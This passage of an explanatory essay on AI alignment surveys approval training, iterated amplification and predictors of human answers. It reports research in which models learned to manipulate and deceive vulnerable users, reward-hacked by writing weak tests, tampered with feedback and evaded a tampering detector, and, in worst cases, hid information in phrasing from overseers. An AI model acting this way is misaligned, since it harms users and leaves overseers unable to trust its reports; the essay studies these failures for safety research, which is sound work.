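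The researchers then assumed that only some therapy users would reward encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. With so few users affected, the model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

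Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. The researchers mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, which did little to change the behaviour but improved scores on the safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and developed a new problem, asking users questions such as whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

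Williams and colleagues also let a trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. The model nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. It seems to have been choosing answers for their effect on the reader. However, the researchers caution that such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

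Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems. But the users were simulated, and parts of the set-up were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would happen with real people.

A study with real people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024), also found that training on human ratings could lead models to mislead their evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues think this result probably understates the effect of training on users' ratings, because a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it and can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses.

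A milder version of the problem appeared in a commercial system in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in offline tests, and the users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it, though some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off.

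These results are all about approval training. A predictor that learns by supervised training from what Hugh writes receives no reward for pleasing him, so we can't conclude from them that it would learn to please him. But the results suggest what might happen if developers rewarded a predictor's subanswers for making Hugh's final answer easier to predict. That reward would also depend on a person's reaction, and the model in the booking and advice settings found ways to change reactions without much training. The model would also learn more about Hugh from his subquestions than it could about an ordinary rater from scores.

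### Asking about a different answer

One remedy still uses the person's approval but changes which action the person judges. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can interfere with the feedback they learn from. The simplest protection would be to have a person rate each action before the agent takes it, so the action cannot affect its own rating, but the agent would then have to wait for the person every time.

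*Decoupled approval* gets a similar result without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the person to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

Suppose a model can send Hugh either a full report, which he would rate 6, or a cheerful one, which he would rate 4. Reading the cheerful report puts him in a good mood, which adds 3 points to whatever he rates next. With ordinary approval training, he rates the report he was sent, so the cheerful report gets 7 and beats the full report's 6. Now suppose the model sends each report half the time and asks him to rate one chosen independently of the one it sent. His good mood then raises each report's average rating by 1.5 points, so the full report averages 7.5 and the cheerful one 5.5.

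Uesato and colleagues prove this for any interference that adds the same amount to every rating. Let δ(*k*) be the honest rating of the action *k* that the agent asks about, π(*k*) the probability that it picks *k*, and *c* the amount added by the action it actually took. The average update is then

average of δ(*k*) × ∇ log π(*k*) + (average of *c*) × (average of ∇ log π(*k*)).

The last term is a product of two averages because the agent drew the actions independently. The average of ∇ log π(*k*) is always zero, since a model can't make all its actions more likely at once, so the interference averages to zero.

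The researchers tested this in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
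| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Comparison agent with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The comparison agent had no incentive to move the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidental tampering. Decoupling with a policy gradient reduced tampering to that rate. The approval came from a network that could already play well, not from a person.

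Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising the agent whenever a detector flagged tampering. The detector caught nearly every episode of tampering by an agent that was new to it, but an agent trained with this penalty learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The proof doesn't cover actions that specifically raise their own ratings. Suppose Hugh would normally rate a vague report 4 and a full report 6, but reading a vague report convinces him that vague reports are fine and adds 3 points to his ratings of vague reports only. If the model sends vague reports with frequency *p*, their average rating under decoupling is 4 + 3*p*. Training therefore favours full reports when *p* is below two thirds and vague ones when it is above. Decoupling still helps, because without it vague reports would score 7 from the start. Uesato and colleagues likewise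 suspect that a guarantee could still hold if the agent chooses such actions rarely enough.

Decoupling makes the person's job harder, because they have to judge an action without seeing what it would lead to. If the action is a written answer, reading it can also sway their judgment. Suppose a model offers to write a novel that would work as propaganda. A judge who reads it may come to share its views and approve of it for that reason. A judge who sees only a summary avoids that influence but may miss the propaganda, which could lie in which characters are likeable and what the novel leaves out. Sending the reader a different novel doesn't help, because the judge still has to read the original to rate it properly.

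### Judging one step at a time

Much of the improvement in the apple game came from training on approval, even without decoupling. The approval-trained agents still tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but they had no reason to look for the blocks because their training was myopic.

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") applies this idea to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it, so a model can learn an early step that leads to reward later in ways nobody understands. With MONA, each step receives only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, so the foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah want the resulting agents to follow long-term strategies that people can predict, even where people would not notice that something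 had gone wrong.

In one of the MONA experiments, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write weak tests that almost any program would pass. Under MONA, it was no longer rewarded for making the next step easier, and it did not learn to write weak tests.

One reason for Hugh's assistant to write a vague report on the crew is that he might then rate its advice about the connection more highly. MONA would remove that reason, but it wouldn't stop the model from flattering him in a single answer, because the flattery is rewarded in the same step. Williams and colleagues got their therapy results in single-turn conversations. MONA also won't teach a good plan if the overseer can't see the value of its first step.

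### Letting the present human judge the plan

The 2026 essay *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (IDA is another name for iterated amplification) defends a related idea, which Christiano called *approval-directed agents*. An agent that tries to maximise a person's future rating has a reason to manipulate that person. An agent could instead choose plans based on what the person thinks of them now. It would then reject a plan to brainwash the person, who would be appalled by it now, even though they would approve of it once brainwashed.

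The essay compares this to people who are proud of being honest because someone they admire values honesty. They would love that person's praise, but they wouldn't lie to get it, because they can imagine what the person would think of the lie. This suggests a capable mind can work this way at least some of the time. The essay leaves open whether anyone could build an AI that does so reliably.

It also discusses two difficulties from Demski. No real person could inspect the billions of plans that such an agent might consider, so the agent would need a learned model of the person, and that model could be wrong. The present human also may not understand the plan. If an agent working on nanotechnology has an idea that depends on undiscovered physics, asking the human what they think of it will not help.

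### What the overseer has to know

Christiano calls this second difficulty the *informed oversight problem*. To rate an action properly, an overseer needs to know everything the model knows that is relevant to whether the action is good. In his first example, a model asked for an original artwork could plagiarize one that the overseer has never seen, and the overseer would rate it as original. Similarly, if someone rewards a system for protecting a network whenever monitoring software detects no attack, the system may learn to hide attacks from the software.

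The overseer does not need to understand everything about how the model works. But in approval training, any relevant fact that the model has and the overseer lacks could let the model earn a higher rating than its action deserves.

One possible answer is iterated amplification, which lets the overseer, Hugh, consult several copies of the model. With their help, he might have access to all the information that one copy has, provided he asks the right questions. But this takes a lot of computation. If rating an answer takes ten times as much computation as producing it, then rating more than one answer in ten takes more computation than producing all the answers.

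Two other proposals try to get the relevant facts out of the model or to punish it for exploiting them:

- **Rewarding explanations.** Christiano suggested adding points for an informative explanation to the overseer's rating. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this fails where a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose an honest account of why the model flattered Hugh would earn 2 points for being informative but bring his rating down from 9.5 to 3. The total would be 5, so the model does better by keeping quiet.
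- **Rare but heavy penalties.** *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* assumes that the overseer has at least a small chance of detecting a forbidden action. The penalty then has to grow as that chance shrinks. If an undetected action earns 10 points and the overseer catches 1% of cases, the penalty must be more than 990 points. The model would still have to take the forbidden action about 100 times, on average, before training penalised it once, and no penalty works if the chance of detection is zero.

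A predictor avoids part of the problem, because nobody has to rate its answer to the main question. Hugh writes his own answer, and a program compares the two. But he still reads the predictor's subanswers while writing and has to decide how far to trust them. If the report on the crew leaves out information the model has, Hugh is no better informed than a rater would be.

### How much prediction gives up

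The strongest reason to prefer prediction is still that supervised training does not reward the model for changing Hugh's mind. Cohen and Hutter (2025) go further in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They examine six published arguments that a very advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including one by Christiano and one by Hubinger and colleagues, and explain why they think all six are flawed.

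The main argument for approval is that a developer who insists on imitation may fall behind competitors whose systems can do things no person would have thought of. The size of this advantage depends on what the overseer can check. Christiano imagines an AI that recommends a particle accelerator design and justifies it with physics nobody can follow. The overseer must either trust an argument they don't understand or reject every design of that kind, which means giving up the same designs as a developer who trained a predictor.

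For a careful overseer, then, approval training adds only the answers that a person can check but wouldn't have found, like the shuttle train. There may be many of these, particularly in fields like mathematics and programming, where checking is often much easier than solving. Amplification can also help a predictor learn some of them. In the train example, Hugh would have to think to ask the model what connects the two gates. If its answer includes the train, he can look it up and add it to his own answer, which then becomes the training label.

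## What can go wrong if the predictor does not steer?

Suppose developers have stopped Hugh's predictor from steering him. It writes the reports he would have written himself, regardless of how he will react, and training has never rewarded it for making him predictable. Its advice could still be bad, and some protections against steering make the remaining problems worse.

### Small errors in a large tree

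If each copy of Hugh asks three subquestions and the tree has four levels below the top, the tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 answers. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.99^121, or about 30%. The final answer will be right more often than that, because some mistakes don't matter and a copy higher up may notice others. But each round of amplification builds on answers that already contain mistakes. Christiano has warned that repeating the process could push the failure rate close to 100%, even if it starts out tiny.

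The usual remedy is to ask several copies and let them vote. A majority of three cuts the error per answer from 1% to about 0.03%. Alternatively, the system can keep asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead. If the right answer comes up with probability *p* and has a single wrong rival, it wins with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Each call to a language model made one move and saw only what it needed for that move. The system threw away replies with warning signs such as a wrong format, and it completed more than a million moves without a mistake. The formula shows why this is possible, even with an error rate of 1% per call:

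| How the system picks each answer | All 121 answers right | All 1,048,575 moves right |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 30% | practically 0 |
| Majority of three | 96% | practically 0 |
| Two votes ahead | 98.8% | practically 0 |
| Three votes ahead | 99.99% | 34% |
| Four votes ahead | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes only about 4.1 calls per answer on average. But Meyerson and colleagues note that the steps must be small enough that the model is likely to get each one right and no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If copies give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, and adding more votes increases the error rate.

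In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried voting on a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. With 11 pieces on each side, voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. With 12, the success rate with voting was only 16%, although the solution has 168 moves. The model got most moves right almost every time, but it kept making the same mistake on a few hard ones. Letting it look eight moves ahead when votes disagreed raised success to 56%, so some errors need more context rather than more votes.

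Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggle with different moves, which suggests that mixing models could help. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a statistical model to show that when errors tend to coincide, the error rate stays above zero even in a very large committee.

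*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. If any two votes have correlation ρ, N votes are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred votes are worth 4.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above 5. Copies of Hugh share all his misconceptions, so their errors are probably highly correlated.

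Voting also works only if different copies can arrive at the same answer. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%. He therefore suggests that three copies discuss the question, each propose an answer, and then vote for every proposal they approve of. The discussion and voting leave less time for the question itself, and the method fails if the one bad copy is much cleverer than the other two.

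Splitting the work more finely doesn't necessarily help either. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study, divided a tax problem among AI workers in five ways. The two coarsest divisions produced 49 and 56 wrong results, often because a worker had picked the wrong country's rules. The two intermediate divisions produced 34 each, and the finest produced 46. In 39 of those 46, the first error came at the last step, where one worker had to reconcile the others' findings, as the top copy of Hugh must.

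Avoiding steering helps here, though it doesn't remove Hugh's own mistakes. If a predictor made every copy of Hugh give the same stock reply, the copies would agree, and a vote among them wouldn't reveal any mistakes.

### Accurate answers, inaccurate tree

Jessica Taylor's example of two answers that always sum to 1 comes from a longer analysis of how well a limited predictor could forecast HCH. She starts with one person answering one question. She models the person as a function H that gives a probability distribution over answers to each question. The predictor draws on K untrusted experts. Each expert has a complete theory of H, and Taylor assumes that one of these theories is right.

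For each question, the predictor either gives a forecast or abstains. When it abstains, it receives the person's real answer and learns from it. An existing technique, *KWIK learning* (for "knows what it knows"), then guarantees with high probability that every forecast is within ε of the good expert's, meaning that the probabilities they give to any set of answers differ by at most ε. The number of abstentions grows roughly as K/ε², where K is the number of experts. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, ten experts would require about 4,000 human answers for an ε of 5% and about 100,000 for an ε of 1%.

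Taylor's standard for the best achievable prediction is a function Ĥ that is within ε of a good forecast on every question. This standard is reasonable, but Ĥ can meet it and still be a poor substitute for H in a tree. Suppose Ĥ has no information about Bob's favourite colour and assigns equal probability to five colours. If the question comes up twice in a computation, the real Bob gives the same answer both times, while two independent samples from Ĥ disagree 80% of the time.

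The good expert knows that the two answers must match, but the predictor may not learn this from it, because another expert could make exactly the same forecast for each question and claim that the answers are independent. Bob's answer to any single question can't prove that expert wrong. Asking him several questions together might, but this takes a lot of effort, and a tree of 121 answers has 7,260 pairs that could be linked, as well as larger groups.

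Small errors in Ĥ also add up. If ε is 1%, the predictor may give a 1% chance each time to a disastrous answer that Hugh would never write, which makes a 70% chance of at least one such answer among the 121. Christiano suggested a stricter rule to Taylor, under which no answer may get more than 1 + ε times the probability that the good expert gives it. The predictor can roughly achieve this by taking the lowest probability that any credible expert gives each answer, then scaling the results to sum to 1. Answers to which the good expert gives almost no probability then remain very unlikely.

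Taylor later doubted the guarantee itself. It requires experts that reason perfectly from their evidence, which no real system does. A hostile expert could put all its effort into a few questions, do very well on them, and cause the predictor to discard better experts.

She has also described, without fully accepting it, an argument that a moderately good predictor may be more dangerous than an excellent one. A system might predict someone's plan by inferring the person's goal and then working out for itself how to achieve it. If it plans well but is mediocre at inferring goals, it will usually predict well but occasionally produce a competent plan for the wrong goal.

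None of this depends on steering. Removing steering slightly widens the gap between Ĥ and H, because a steering predictor would get closer to its target by making Hugh's answers vary less. If a full report leaves Hugh undecided about his connection, two samples of his answer disagree half the time. After the vague report, which makes him say yes 95% of the time, they disagree 9.5% of the time.

### What people would say and what is true

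Suppose Hugh believes his two gates are next to each other, but the predictor has a map showing that they are far apart. It predicts the report Hugh would have written, so it leaves out the long walk between the gates. Hugh misses his connection, even though the prediction is accurate and nobody has steered him.

Christiano contrasts two policies that a model could learn from human answers. Under the *intended policy*, the model answers honestly by translating the information it has into ordinary language. Under the *instrumental policy*, it predicts what a person would say and outputs that. In his example, a model watches several days of video and then answers questions such as whether Alice will take the train home. If the model can infer that someone is going to blackmail Alice, an honest answer would mention the blackmail. A predicted human answer would omit it whenever the blackmailer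 would have fooled people.

Christiano sees two reasons why training might favour the instrumental policy. It fits the labels better, since it also reproduces people's mistakes. It may also be simpler, because a model that has learned to predict the world has already learned to predict people and only needs to output what they would say. For illustration, he supposes that specifying this last step takes 1,000 bits, while specifying rules for translating what the model has learned into language takes 10,000.

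His proposed remedy would offset the complexity of the translation rules by using them to simplify the model of people. The AI gives both an honest answer and a forecast of the human one, and the two must agree on questions that people get right. Since people mostly use language correctly, the rules for honest answers then contain much of the information needed to describe people, and the model of people needs about 10,000 fewer bits. This saving only removes the disadvantage of honesty, so to favour honesty, developers must also add questions that people get wrong and a slower process, perhaps with AI help, gets right.

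The proposal could also reward steering, because a model could make its two answers agree by keeping the world so simple that every question has an easy answer. Christiano again proposes a stop-gradient, which treats the honest answer as fixed, though he was uneasy about relying on it. He expected few details of the plan to survive. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up based on work with him, describes many problems and fixes for some of them.

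The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, later offered prizes for solutions to a broader version of the problem, *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). A camera watches a diamond, and a thief takes the diamond after hacking the camera to show it still in place. Asked whether the diamond is there, a *human simulator* says yes, because a person watching the footage would. A *direct translator* says no. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* report 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, along with a way in which each main type of proposal could fail:

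- **Reward answers that depend on what is really happening.** The human simulator can use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers, and pick different stories that all fit the footage.
- **Reward answers that help another AI.** The simulator can hide information in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check.
- **Penalise answers that change abruptly when the world changes slightly.** The model may store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning.

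These are worst cases, and the organisation does not claim that real models would behave this way. But the basic difficulty applies more generally. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that developers can't give feedback that depends directly on something they do not observe.

The paper gives the example of an AI weather reporter. If the developers see only the instrument readings and never the sky, they can reward a report for fitting the readings but not for being right about the sunshine.

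*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to use information the model already has. Developers train the model under several levels of oversight and specify which level applies. When they later use the model, they ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. The paper cites earlier findings that a model's internal activity can indicate whether a statement is true even when the model's text is misleading. But the model might still answer as if the ideal evaluator were a very careful person who can see only the footage.

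This gap matters less on questions of values, such as how much risk a city should accept, because Hugh's considered judgment is the standard there. Counterfactual oversight, the strictest protection against steering, widens the gap on factual questions. It trains on answers that Hugh gives without help, and without help he is less likely to find out about the gates.

### Predicting the wrong author

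A predictor can also be accurate about the wrong source. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the process that collected a language model's training text to a camera, and treats the model as a predictor of what that camera would record. On this view, given a prompt, the model infers what sort of world would contain that text and predicts what comes next.

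The choice of prompt therefore matters a lot. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, it wrote a report with a purported solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or only a prediction of what such a report would look like.

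Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly that the most likely author of a brilliant text may be an AI with bad intentions. Suppose a predictor assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a person having already solved alignment, and a one-in-100,000 chance to a hidden AI having done so. If a prompt establishes that a solution exists, the predictor should assign about a 91% probability to the AI having written it. Asking for a text from the future makes great progress more plausible, but the future may also contain more such AIs. They do not take a position on whether it is safer to ask for a text from the present or from the future.

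One recommendation is to ask the predictor for the work of humans in a world without advanced AI. Developers could label training texts with their date and web address, then specify a trustworthy source in the prompt. They could also add details that make fiction and parody less likely. But a prompt can only describe what would appear in the data, so it can specify that an article is on a researcher's page but not that the researcher wrote it.

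Iterated amplification has a version of this problem built in. In the 2018 procedure, X learned from answers by H', the model that imitates the human, so X was predicting an AI. If H' misrepresents the human in some situation, X will learn the mistake and its loss won't reveal it. Comparing X's answers with those of real people would reveal the mistake, but only if those people hadn't copied their answers from an assistant.

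Hubinger and colleagues assume that their predictor is myopic. The danger remains because an accurate prediction of what a manipulative author would write is itself manipulative. Hugh could read a report designed to change his mind even though the predictor was not optimizing for that.

### Does the danger move into HCH?

Some critics think that imitating HCH only moves the hard part of alignment elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds that if a system's plans reliably bring about particular distant results, something must have reasoned about those results. In a discussion with Hubinger, another participant argued on Yudkowsky's behalf that a predictor that fails to capture HCH's planning is too weak to be useful, while one that captures it also captures whatever is dangerous about it. On this argument, deception is one more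 way to reach a goal, so a filter that removed deception but kept the useful strategies would need to be about as complicated as human values.

Hubinger answers that developers should imitate something that isn't deceptive. He tends to think HCH is not dangerous, and developers would imitate it because running it would take more resources than anyone has. But he thinks HCH is probably not capable enough.

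He would therefore give a myopic system a more ambitious target, such as finding the explanation *h* with the highest value of

HCH's prior probability for *h* × probability of the data given *h*.

HCH only has to judge how plausible an explanation is before seeing the data, and the machine searches for explanations. If HCH gives one explanation 10% and another 1%, but the data are 50 times more probable under the second, the second ends up five times as likely as the first. Hubinger considers this safe only if the system doing the search is myopic. A system that looked further ahead could favour explanations because of what they would lead people to do.

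Yudkowsky's own objection was about the quality of the copy. Another participant had imagined simulating a trusted man called Bob at high speed for a million years of thought. Yudkowsky replied that perfect copies of Bob would arrive years too late to matter, and that imperfect copies doing vast amounts of work would be deadly. Hubinger accepted this as an argument against plain imitative amplification. He wouldn't consider a model safe to amplify, or perhaps even to train, just because it behaves like Bob. He defends a system that really has the goal of imitating HCH.

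A critique of Christiano's approach published by MIRI objects that it leaves too much undecided. The critic found that Christiano's answer to one objection tended to make another harder to meet, and saw no single concrete version in which everything worked. The demand for such a version is fair, and the experiments so far don't satisfy it. *Human-AI Complementarity* lists iterated amplification among the methods that researchers have proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

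Avoiding steering matters for Hubinger's side of this dispute because his argument depends on an imitator that adds no deception of its own. But avoiding steering doesn't address the planning inside HCH or make HCH more capable.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) provides some evidence on capability. It describes a study in which handing out subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks showed what a conversation was about, but nobody had to judge whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. A tree of Hughs could fail in the same way if each copy checked one passage of a report and none asked why the report left out the walk between the gates.
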